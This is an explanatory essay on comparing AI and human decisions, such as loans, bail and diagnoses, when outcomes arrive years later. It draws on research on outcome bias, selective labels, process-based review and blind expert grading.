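# Judging whether an AI system decides better than a human when outcomes arrive years later

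## What makes one decision better than another, and why late outcomes hide it

Feedback on a decision is delayed when the result becomes known only long after the decision. A driver who brakes too late finds out at once, but a bank that grants a five-year loan may wait the full five years to learn whether the borrower repays. A judge who releases a defendant waits months to learn whether the defendant comes back for trial, and a doctor who advises against a cancer screening may wait longer than either the bank or the judge to learn the result.

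Organisations now hand some of these decisions to AI systems, or show an AI system's advice to the person who decides. They would like to know whether this improves decisions, preferably without waiting years for the outcomes. The deciders to compare are a human alone, an AI system alone, and a human with AI advice. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared all three for bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrestee on a signed promise to return or demands a cash deposit. The main AI system in their study was the Public Safety Assessment, a simple, fixed formula that calculates risk scores from age and criminal history. They also tried a large language model in the judge's place, and the problem of comparison is the same for both systems.

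### A good decision and a good result

A decision is good if it was the best choice given what the decider could have known at the time. Chance also affects the result, so a good decision can end badly and a careless one can end well. Decision analysts regard this as elementary. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote one of them, Ward Edwards, who calls a decision "a bet" that others should judge by its stakes and odds.

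Expected value combines stakes and odds into one number by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. Suppose a lender has money for only one loan. A repaid loan earns 1,000 and a default costs 4,000. On all the available evidence, applicant A has a 5% chance of defaulting and applicant B has a 30% chance.

- Lending to A: 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 4,000 = +750
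- Lending to B: 0.70 × 1,000 − 0.30 × 4,000 = −500

A is clearly the better choice. But if whether one applicant repays is independent of whether the other does, then in 3.5% of such pairs (0.05 × 0.70) A defaults and B would have repaid. The lender who chose A loses 4,000, while a rival who chose B gains 1,000. The rival still made the worse decision, but many observers would rate it higher, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias.

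Results can still provide evidence about the quality of a decision. The calculation above took the 5% as given, but in practice somebody estimated it. Baron and Hershey point out that an evaluator who does not know what the decider knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a hint that the decider misjudged the odds. They also allow that results from a run of similar decisions can correct beliefs about probabilities, just as repeated draws from a deck of unknown make-up gradually reveal what it contains. One default among applicants to whom a lender assigned a 5% risk is consistent with that estimate, but 150 defaults in 1,000 would mean that the estimates were too low.

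Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, applies the distinction to AI systems with the example of an insurer that must route each new claim to ordinary handling or to a specialist. A claim that looked routine may get worse for reasons that no reasonable procedure could have foreseen. If the insurer later labels every routing decision by how the claim ended and scores the AI system against those labels, the score will partly reflect luck.

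### Better over many cases, and better at what

A single result depends on both judgment and luck, so "better" has to describe a decision rule, which is the way a decider turns the information in a case into a choice. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* states that consistently better decisions lead to consistently better outcomes, though no single outcome is guaranteed. Over 1,000 pairs like A and B, a rule that always picks the A applicant has an expected gain of 750,000, and a rule that always picks B has an expected loss of 500,000. With that many pairs, luck is very unlikely to put the second rule ahead.

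Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, give the standard formal version, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Write X for the facts recorded about a case, π for the decision rule, and Y(d) for the outcome that follows if the decision is d. A loss function ℓ assigns a number to each combination of decision and outcome, higher for worse. The rule's risk is then its average loss over all the cases it will meet:

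R(π) = E[ℓ(π(X); Y(π(X)))]

The better rule is the one with the lower risk, meaning the lower average loss. The formula is simple because it leaves open the difficult choices of how to define the outcome Y and the loss ℓ.

One of those choices is which outcome to measure. In the Dane County study, it could be failure to appear in court, any new crime, or new violent crime, and a rule can be better at avoiding one of these and worse at avoiding another. Another choice is the time horizon. A borrower who pays for three years and stops in the fourth counts as a success at three years and a default at five, so a comparison that stops early may favour whichever decider approves such borrowers.

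The hardest choice is usually the loss ratio, which is how bad one kind of error counts relative to the other. For a lender the two errors are approving someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid. Let a wrongful refusal cost 1 and a default cost r. If an applicant's chance of default is p, approval has an expected loss of p × r and refusal an expected loss of 1 − p. Approval is the better choice when p × r < 1 − p, which rearranges to

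p < 1 / (1 + r)

With the money figures above, r is 4,000 / 1,000 = 4, so the lender should approve any applicant whose chance of default is below 20%. The cut-off falls to 10% if r is 9 and rises to 50% if r is 1, which might suit someone who thinks refusing a creditworthy family is as bad as a default. Two deciders with different ratios can therefore agree on every applicant's chance of default, disagree about whom to approve, and each be correct by their own ratio.

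Something similar may be happening in the bail data. Ben-Michael and colleagues count 943 hearings in which the judge did not see the formula's recommendation. In 195 of them the formula called for cash bail and the judge did not, while in only 89 the reverse was true. The formula is harsher than the judges, and they find that it tends to call for cash bail more often for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Whether that counts against the formula depends on how many unnecessary demands for cash one would accept to prevent one crime. Using a plain error rate still involves that choice, because it counts both errors equally and so sets the loss ratio to 1.

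Sometimes the loss ratio does not matter. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) describes each decider by two rates. For a lender, these would be the share of good payers it turns away and the share of future defaulters it catches. If the machine turns away fewer good payers and catches more defaulters than the human, it is better at every loss ratio. If each decider does better on one rate, which is better overall depends on the ratio, so someone has to choose one.

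### Delay, chance and the outcome nobody sees

Even after the outcome, the horizon and the ratio are settled, comparing decisions by their results is hard. Tversky and Kahneman describe the obstacles in explaining why people fail to learn from their errors. Outcomes come late and are hard to tie to one action. Variability in the environment makes them unreliable as feedback, especially when they are rare. Often nobody learns what the other choice would have led to. Tversky and Kahneman add that the most important decisions are unique, but this matters less for loans and bail, where similar cases arrive every day.

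A bank that starts comparing a human and an AI system on five-year loans today gets its last results more than five years from now, when the AI system has probably been replaced several times and the economy has changed. In the meantime a borrower may lose a job or fall ill, so a default in year four is only loosely connected to what a loan officer could have read in the application. Walls (2016), in *What's a Good Decision?*, notes that managers want to call a decision good or bad immediately, before the results are in.

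Chance would affect outcomes even if they arrived overnight. A larger sample reduces its influence, but telling which of two nearly equal rules is better takes more cases than most people would guess.

The last obstacle is that no record contains the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened had the decider made the other choice. Collecting more cases of the same kind does not remove this obstacle. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named it the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". In one of his examples, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and takes a test at the end. The test shows how the child did, but the same child cannot also have spent that year on the old programme, so nobody observes what difference the new one made to that child.

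Holland describes two ways around the problem. The first assumes that a unit stays the same between trials. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off can be fairly confident about what each position does, because the room has not changed in between. This assumption suits borrowers poorly, since a year with a loan leaves a person in a different position from a year without one. The second compares average outcomes between cases that received different treatments, which is a further reason to judge rules over many cases. Holland adds that how cases come to receive each treatment matters a great deal. A bank's past loans are a poor basis for this comparison because the bank chose whom to approve. Its records therefore lack repayment outcomes for the applicants it rejected, a gap statisticians call selective labels.

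How much the missing outcome matters depends partly on what the evaluator counts as a loss. Koch and Imai consider a physician who decides whether to treat patients at risk of death. Some patients would survive only with treatment, and others would survive either way. If the physician treats one of each, both live, and a loss function based only on what happened scores the two decisions the same, although only one patient needed the treatment. To distinguish the decisions, the loss function must also include the outcome of the option not chosen. But Koch and Imai prove that, even when treatment is as good as random among patients with the same recorded facts, data can reveal a rule's average loss only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible outcome. Data generally can't reveal the average of a loss that depends on the combination of outcomes, such as one with an extra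 penalty for treating someone who would have lived untreated and dies of the treatment.

Lending is a simpler case. A refused applicant cannot default on a loan that was never made, so the only unknown about any applicant is whether they would repay if approved. The lender's two possible errors, approving someone who would default and refusing someone who would repay, both depend on that outcome, so a loss function based on it passes Koch and Imai's test. But the lender never observes the outcome for the people it refuses.

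### Why experience does not fix this

Thirty years in the job probably won't teach a loan officer to tell good decisions from bad ones by feel. The psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments explains why. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it connects each result to the judgment that led to it. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells his original example of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted the disease. Each case made him more confident, but he was always right because his hands were carrying typhoid from one patient to the next.

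Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases a person learns from with the cases the person must later judge. They call the environment kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. In one of their wicked cases, a personnel manager hires only applicants with high test scores and so never sees how the low scorers would have done. Similarly, a loan officer never sees whether the applicants the bank turned down would have repaid. In another of their cases, the pool of applicants has changed without the manager noticing. Long delays make this more likely, since the loans that have just ended went to people who applied five years ago. Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples might not help when the mismatch is systematic. A loan officer who wrongly refuses a certain kind of applicant will keep refusing them and never see evidence that this is a mistake.

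Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also argue that experience produces expertise only when feedback is immediate and accurate and the task is predictable. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), written jointly by researchers from two schools that had long disagreed about intuition, similarly concludes that whether to trust an expert's hunch depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert had a chance to learn its regularities.

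None of this favours the AI system by default, because the gaps are in the records. A model trained on a bank's past loans learns from the applicants the bank approved, much as the loan officer did. It may find weak patterns that the officer missed, but it has no more information than the officer about how the refused applicants would have behaved.

### An invented lender

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A bank receives 10,000 applications for five-year loans. A human officer decides every one, and the bank acts only on the officer's choices. An AI system reads the same applications, and the bank stores what it would have chosen. Five years later the records look like this:

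| | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 5,000 | 400 |
| Only the human approves | 1,000 | 200 |
| Only the AI system approves | 1,000 | unknown |
| Both refuse | 3,000 | unknown |

The human approved 6,000 people, of whom 600 defaulted, a rate of 10%. The AI system would also have approved 6,000. The two agree on 8,000 applicants, and those applicants cannot make either decider better than the other, whatever happened to them. Everything depends on the 2,000 disagreement cases. (In the Dane County hearings the judge and the formula disagreed about 30% of the time, so a fifth is not far-fetched.)

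Half of the cases where the human and the AI system disagreed have results. Of the 1,000 applicants whom only the human approved, 200 defaulted, or 20%, which is the cut-off for a loss ratio of 4. With the earlier money figures, the 800 repaid loans earned 800,000 and the 200 defaults lost 800,000, so the bank broke even on this group. At a ratio of 3 the human was right to lend to them as a group, and at 5 the AI system was right to refuse. The ratio doesn't affect which decider ranks higher, though, because both approve the same number of people, so whichever approves fewer defaulters also turns away fewer people who would have repaid.

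Among the loans with known results that the AI system would have approved, 400 of 5,000 defaulted, which is 8% against the human's 10%. A vendor could publish that comparison and every number would be true, but it leaves out the 1,000 people whom the AI system wanted to approve and the human turned away, perhaps for good reasons. The bank never lent to them, so waiting another five years will not show whether they would have repaid. To show that the AI system decides better, the bank would have to find that out or use something else in place of that knowledge.

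## How people judge a decision once they know how it turned out

A bank that wants to compare its loan officer with its AI system might start by asking experienced staff to review old files. Those staff will often know which loans defaulted. Psychologists have studied how such knowledge affects people's judgment since the 1970s, and the effect is large enough to determine the result of a close comparison on its own.

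### The same decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey asked whether people rate a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. Raters might reasonably take a bad result as a sign that the decider had overlooked something. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey described each decision as a gamble with stated odds and made clear that the decider had no other information.

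In one experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the gap between ratings for good and bad outcomes averaged 0.70 points. Each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the gap smaller.

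Medical cases leave some room for doubt about what the physician knew, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment using money gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Forty participants rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The experimenters also told them what the other option would have paid. When the man took the certain $200, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Ratings are therefore also biased when people learn what the other option would have led to, which real records don't show.

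Two of the experiments examined whom people would trust in future. In one, 29 participants predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Other hospital staff carried out the operations, so the physicians' surgical skill could not explain the results. Baron and Hershey kept only the ratings from participants who said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, and these participants still rated physicians 3.4 points higher after good outcomes. The difference is small, but an organisation makes this kind of prediction when it chooses who will handle its next thousand cases.

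In the other, 111 students said whether they would let a fellow student choose between two decks of cards for them. Each read about only one ending. Among those who read that the fellow student won, 18 became more willing and 1 became less willing. Among those who read about a loss, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The remaining 67 did not change. For about half, the fellow student had first drawn from a deck of unknown make-up and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after the unknown deck has produced a losing card than after it has produced a winning one, so in this version the losing student had chosen better, but participants still preferred the winner.

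Baron and Hershey tested one explanation in an experiment with 41 participants. A death on the operating table might draw attention to the arguments against operating and make them seem stronger. The participants' ratings of each argument fitted this explanation when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when the patient had decided or when the choice was about a diagnostic test, so shifting attention is at best part of the cause.

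### A larger replication, and what raters think they should do

The original heart experiment had only twenty students, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it online with 692 participants, each of whom read only one version. They measured the outcome's effect on ratings with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. It was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. The corresponding values for the original experiment were 0.53 and 0.21, though Aiyer and colleagues caution that the change of design makes the two sets hard to compare.

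*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes the heart case in two waves. Its materials list two death rates for the operation, 8% and 2%, apparently with the higher one in the version where the patient lives. If so, the operation was safer in the version where the patient died, yet people rated that decision lower.

| Average rating of the decision to operate (−3 to 3) | Patient lives | Operation fails |
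|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician decides | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient decides | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| *Twin-2K-500*, first wave | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| *Twin-2K-500*, fourth wave | 1.64 | 1.04 |

Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so their data can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

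People in the two studies gave different answers about whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment. Seven said that outcomes should not count and one was unsure. In the replication, the average answer was above 4 in every group on a scale where 5 meant that outcomes should definitely count. The wording may explain some of the difference, since a participant could take "the outcome" to include what the operation might lead to. The samples also differed, with students at one university in the original and online workers in the replication.

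In both studies, people who meant to ignore outcomes still gave higher ratings after success. Four of the eight students believed they had ignored the outcomes, but each of them rated successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. In the replication, the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision at 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. So a bank can't solve the problem by choosing reviewers who believe that outcomes should not count.

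### Hindsight bias is a separate problem

Knowing the result also makes it seem to have been more likely, an effect called hindsight bias. Fischhoff showed this in 1975, in experiments that Baron and Hershey describe. He gave people a scenario, told some of them how it ended, and asked those people what probability someone who didn't know the ending would give it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave. Fischhoff also found that knowing the ending changed which details of the scenario people considered relevant.

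Hindsight bias could produce outcome bias. A reviewer who learns that a borrower defaulted may come to believe that the risk was obviously 30%, when the file supported 10%, and logically conclude that the officer should have refused the loan. But outcome bias can also arise when everyone knows the odds, as in the roulette gambles.

In *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues used three existing data sets to test how much of outcome bias (judging a decision by its result) is explained by hindsight bias (thinking a result was more likely once it is known). In the first, 87 people judged a couple who had put their life savings into a mutual fund. The fund's result strongly affected how they rated the decision, and their estimates of the odds explained none of that effect. In the second, 121 people judged a social worker who had not reported a child's broken arm.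 The researchers' poster is inconsistent about this study, with the estimates explaining none of the effect according to the results panel but part of it according to the summary. In the third, 79 people judged a gun control law, and their estimates explained a small part of the effect. Most of the result's effect remained unexplained in all three.

By contrast, Quinn and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Oeberst and Goeckenjan that how foreseeable a murder seemed did explain judgments of negligence. That makes some sense, because negligence depends partly on what someone should have foreseen. If a bank writes down the estimated risk of each loan in advance, it protects against hindsight bias but leaves most of the outcome bias in place.

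### When a result is fair evidence

The objection that a bad result suggests bad judgment holds only when the judge lacks information the decider had. In the heart case, the judge knows everything the physician knew. The operation kills 8% of patients whether the physician thought hard or tossed a coin, so a death doesn't help the judge tell which happened. If the physician had instead examined the patient and the judge had not seen the notes, a death would be some evidence of carelessness, because a careless physician would miss warning signs and more of that physician's patients would die.

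The missing information can also be about something the decider did. In a pilot study, some of Baron and Hershey's participants said that outcomes should count because they reflected the physician's surgical skill. This was reasonable, so in the later version other staff performed the surgery.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by Outcomes: When Is It Justified?*, criticised research on judgment by outcomes for failing to establish that such judgment is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning that because careless decisions tend to end badly, a decision that ended badly was probably careless. Lipshitz is right that this conclusion doesn't follow, since careful decisions may end badly almost as often. But if careless decisions fail more often than careful ones,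 a failure is still some evidence of carelessness, provided the judge can't already see how the decision was made.

A bad outcome can be better evidence about a person's decision than about an AI system's. A loan officer may have met the applicant and noticed things that never reached the file, so a default is some evidence about what the officer saw and misread. An AI system had only the stored application, and the bank can show reviewers the same document. Whether the borrower repays depends on the borrower and the loan, not on how the system weighed the file. Reviewers therefore learn hardly anything about the system's decision from a single default, beyond a slight hint that it underestimated the risk.

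### Judging by results can reward the worse rule

Raters judge by results even when they have watched the decider and have a reason to judge correctly. In *Understanding outcome bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) ran an experiment in which one participant, the principal, judged how hard another, the agent, had worked. The principals could see the agents' effort perfectly, but luck still affected their judgments. Brownback and Kuhn found that this weakened the agents' incentive to work hard.

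The economist Loewenfeld describes a way in which the bias could do more damage. In his experiment an agent picks one of two lotteries for a principal, who sees the choice and the result and then decides whether to pay a bonus. One lottery is clearly better but pays less than the other in most situations. That sounds impossible, so take an invented case with three equally likely situations:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
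|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Lottery B | 20 | 30 | 0 |

Across three equally likely situations, lottery A pays 10, 20 and 30, while lottery B pays 20, 30 and nothing. Both offer the same chance of winning 20 or 30, but A's remaining prize is 10 and B's is nothing, so anyone who likes money should choose A. But B pays more in two of the three situations, so a principal who awards bonuses by comparing results would usually reward the agent for choosing B. Loewenfeld's model predicts that outcome bias can lead principals to encourage the choice they like least.

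The same problem arises in lending, because most loans that are bad bets still get repaid. Among the invented bank's applicants whom only the human officer approved, 80% repaid. Reviewers who saw the results in those files would side with the officer four times out of five, even if losses on the other 20% made lending to the group unprofitable overall.

### Do people judge a machine's results differently?

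A comparison between human and AI deciders might still be accurate if knowing the result shifted the ratings of both by the same amount and both had similar luck. The evidence on whether the shifts are equal is mixed.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) write in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that people tend to trust humans more even when the algorithm predicts more accurately, because they lose confidence in it quickly once it errs. One reason may be that people think algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. If reviewers forgive defaults on loans that a human officer approved but not on loans that an AI system approved, they could rate the officer higher despite a worse record.

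Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, ran a field experiment with 329 students at a German university who received topics for their courses. Some were told that the lecturer had assigned the topics and others that an AI had, but the same simple matching procedure assigned them all. Students who liked their topic rated the process as fairer and trusted it more, whichever decider they had been told about. For fairness, the data were about five times more likely if the supposed decider did not matter than if it did. They were about eleven times more likely if a good or bad topic affected ratings of the lecturer and the AI equally than if it affected them differently.

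That is fairly strong evidence for equal treatment, but only in a mild setting. Getting a dull seminar topic matters much less than being refused a mortgage, and no student saw the AI make a mistake. Esch and colleagues also did not control who got a good topic. They asked students how favourable the result was, and students who disliked the process may have rated their topic lower as well. Wang and colleagues did control the result, by telling online workers at random that an algorithm had passed or failed them for a valuable qualification. Workers who were told they had passed rated the algorithm as fairer, and the result affected their ratings more than whether the algorithm had similar error rates across demographic groups. However, the study did not include a human decider for comparison.

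Other findings suggest that people sometimes judge machines less harshly than they judge humans. One paper's title states its result: *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) tells managers that people may accept bad news more readily when an AI made the decision. The study reported in Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* suggests that people would rather have an algorithm decide but are happier with the decisions humans make.

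People's reactions to a decision also depend on how the decision-maker is presented. In Cui and Yasseri (2026), teams of three solved a puzzle, and a manager then gave one player a bonus. Players who missed out reacted more negatively when the manager was an AI presented as female, even though the decision was the same. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), gender labels made no significant difference when the AI manager appeared only as text. Unfavourable decisions lowered its ratings for fairness, trust and competence, but describing it as competent softened the reaction.

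Some of these studies may conflict because they measured different things. Someone can feel less outrage at a machine because it had no bad intentions, and still be quicker to stop using it. Few of the studies measured how good a third party thinks the decision was, which is what the bank needs to know. Until someone measures that for loans or bail, we have no known way to correct reviewers' ratings, so it is safer not to show reviewers how the decisions turned out.

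### Keeping the result out of the rating

Several easier remedies do not work well. Baron and Hershey concluded that understanding the bias is not enough to remove it, which is consistent with the ratings from people who said they were ignoring outcomes. Brownback and Kuhn let principals decide whether to learn about the agent's luck, and the principals did not avoid the information. When agents controlled the information instead, they used that control to escape punishment. Having an independent third party judge the agent also failed, so an outside auditor who sees the results is not a safeguard.

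Directing attention to what the decider intended and knew seems to reduce outcome bias, but not remove it. Aiyer and colleagues report that Sezer and colleagues reduced the bias in 2016 by making the decider's intentions more prominent before people gave their ratings. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest reanalysing a decision that went badly from the decider's position at the time. On a review form, reviewers could record the facts available on the day, and the odds those facts supported, before rating the decision.

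It is more reliable to collect the rating before the reviewer knows the result. The argument for this is mostly logical, since a result the reviewer doesn't know can't influence the rating. Baron and Hershey's first experiment also hints that reviewers may be reluctant to change a rating they have already written down when the result arrives. Students in the experiment gave the two versions of a case equal ratings in 46% of pairs, and many said they were deliberately repeating their first answer.

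Reviewers should see only what existed on the day of the decision, because later documents can reveal the outcome even when the recorded result has been deleted. Two years of reminder letters in a file, for example, reveal a default. The way files are chosen can also reveal the outcome. Organisations seldom hold inquiries into decisions that went well, and a reviewer who receives a file from the complaints department can guess how it ended. Drawing files at random avoids this. In some settings, the outcome cannot be hidden. *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (2002) deals with negligence suits against auditors, where jurors learn that a fraud went undetected because the suit is about that failure.

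Delayed feedback helps in this case because nobody yet knows how this month's five-year loans will turn out. The bank can have reviewers rate the officer's and the AI system's choices now, without having to hide the outcomes from them.

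## Reviewing the reasoning before any outcome is known

On the day of a loan decision, reviewers have the application, the choice and any reasons the decider gave. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) lists four marks of a good decision they could look for: it fits the facts, it fits the values of whoever is deciding, it can work in practice, and it leaves room to change course as new information arrives. Someone can follow every step of the right process and still start from a badly wrong probability. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, the consultancy SDG's account of its own method, is therefore too optimistic when it claims that anyone who follows the right process can know at the time that the decision was good.

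### Reviewing one loan

Suppose the invented bank's officer refuses a self-employed builder and the AI system would approve him. The officer puts his chance of default at 25% and the AI system puts it at 15%. As before, a repaid loan earns 1,000 and a default costs 4,000, so the bank should lend below a 20% chance of default. A reviewer could ask:

1. Which options did the decider consider?
2. Did the decider read the file correctly and use the facts that matter?
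3. What supports the estimated chance of default?
4. How bad did the decider count a default relative to a wrongful refusal?
5. Does the choice follow from those probabilities and values?

Reviewers easily overlook whether the deciders considered all the options. Here both chose between approving and refusing, but the bank could also have asked the builder for more tax returns. Suppose the bank earns 1,000 if he repays and loses 4,000 if he defaults. Suppose also that his chance of default is 25% on the current file, and that the returns are equally likely to show that it is 10% or 40%. Approving him at once has an expected loss of 250, and refusing him earns nothing. If the bank asks first and lends only if the returns show 10%, its expected profit is 0.5 × (0.90 × 1,000 − 0.10 × 4,000) = 250, minus the cost of asking. If asking costs less than 250, both deciders missed the best option.

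To check the information behind a decision, the reviewer compares the stated reasons with the file. An AI system may cite an income that appears nowhere in the application. An officer who met the builder may have relied on something the builder said, which the reviewer can't weigh unless the officer wrote it down.

Probabilities are harder to check. A reviewer can start with how often similar borrowers defaulted in the past. If 18% of self-employed borrowers with similar debts defaulted, the officer's reasoning should justify an estimate seven points higher, and the AI system's reasoning should justify one three points lower. The 18% is only a rough guide, since it comes from applicants the bank approved.

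The reviewer can easily check that each choice follows from the decider's own estimate, since the officer's 25% is above the cut-off and the AI system's 15% is below it. They disagree only about the builder's chance of default. If the officer had written 15% and still refused, the refusal would make sense only if a default were more than 5.7 times (0.85 / 0.15) as bad as a wrongful refusal. The reviewer could then ask whether the officer holds that view or doesn't believe the 15%.

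Reviewing the reasoning reveals misread files, missing options and choices that contradict the reasons given for them. It can't show whether an estimate of 15% or 25% is closer to the truth.

### Does sound reasoning lead to better results?

Some of the oldest evidence comes from foreign policy. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how US presidents handled 19 crises and counted how many of seven symptoms of poor decision-making appeared in each. Outside experts rated the outcomes. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse for US interests and were more likely to increase international conflict. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, found a similar link in 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. Group structure and information processing were both related to the results,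 while stress and time pressure mattered very little.

These samples are small. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, also objected that Herek and colleagues had relied on incomplete sources for the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of their cases. The researchers also judged the process from histories written after everyone knew the result. A historian who knows that a crisis ended badly may look harder for mistakes, so outcome bias could explain part of the link.

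Experiments on accountability avoid that problem. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, distinguish between holding people accountable for their efforts to achieve a result and for the result itself. A research team compared the two during a ten-month forecasting tournament sponsored by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. The 1,850 participants forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

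The team trained everyone in the main comparison in the same good practices, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. It then scored one group on accuracy alone, another on process alone, and a third on both equally. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, trained forecasters rated the participants' written reasons without seeing the accompanying forecasts.

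| What the group answered for | Error of the group's average forecast (0 is best, 2 is worst) | Readings of its written reasons after which the reader changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Process and accuracy | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |

The group that was scored on process made the least accurate forecasts and wrote the most persuasive reasons. When readers changed their forecasts, reasons from the process group improved their accuracy no more than reasons from the other groups did. The gap in accuracy between the process and accuracy groups grew over the season, though it was smaller for individual forecasters than for the group averages.

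In all three groups, participants who reported following the recommended practices more often were also more accurate, so good process may still be useful. But rewarding people for signs of good reasoning produced less accuracy than rewarding accuracy directly. A bank with five-year loans can't reward accuracy in the same way, because those forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month. The result is still a warning for the bank. If loan officers know how reviewers score their reasons, or if a developer trains an AI system on those scores, the reasons may improve more than the decisions.

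Other studies suggest that the kind of task matters. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports that answering for process improved judgment in simple tasks, but that this advantage did not extend to complex ones, where the meaning of one piece of information depends on another. Lending is partly complex in this sense, since a large debt means something different for a newly qualified doctor than for someone about to retire. By contrast, *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) reports that managers choosing which projects to fund made better decisions, and more often got the best results, when they focused on process. Chang's dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), concludes that accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks involving a lot of chance,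 and sometimes worsened it.

### Experts grading without knowing who decided

Reviewers who know which choice came from a machine may judge it differently, so it makes sense to hide the source. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, hid it in a comparison using 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians each read the patients' records as they stood at three points and listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

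| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients, and the two physicians were right for 42 and 38. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission.

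*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the grading. Two physicians who co-wrote the study read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then scored every list from 0 to 5 by how close it came to that diagnosis. To disguise the source, a separate language model spelled out abbreviations and put all the lists into the same format. The graders usually said they couldn't tell whether a list came from a human or an AI. They gave the same score only 54% of the time before discussing their differences.

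A bank could also disguise who made each decision and use independent graders. But the medical graders could check their judgments against the final diagnosis from later doctors, and a bank doesn't yet know whether this month's borrowers will repay. Its graders would have to use their own opinion as the standard.

The study also can't show how o1 would do with people whom doctors sent home, because the hospital had admitted every patient in it. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that offering a second opinion on a diagnosis is not the same as managing a patient in real time. Brodeur and colleagues themselves note that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and a diagnosis settles only part of that.

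#### Scores for management plans

The same paper reports a larger gap in a comparison that did not involve these patients. An early version of the model, o1-preview, had a median score of 89% on questions about what to do next in five written cases. Physicians using ordinary reference sources had a median of 34%, and those who could also use the older GPT-4 model had 41%.

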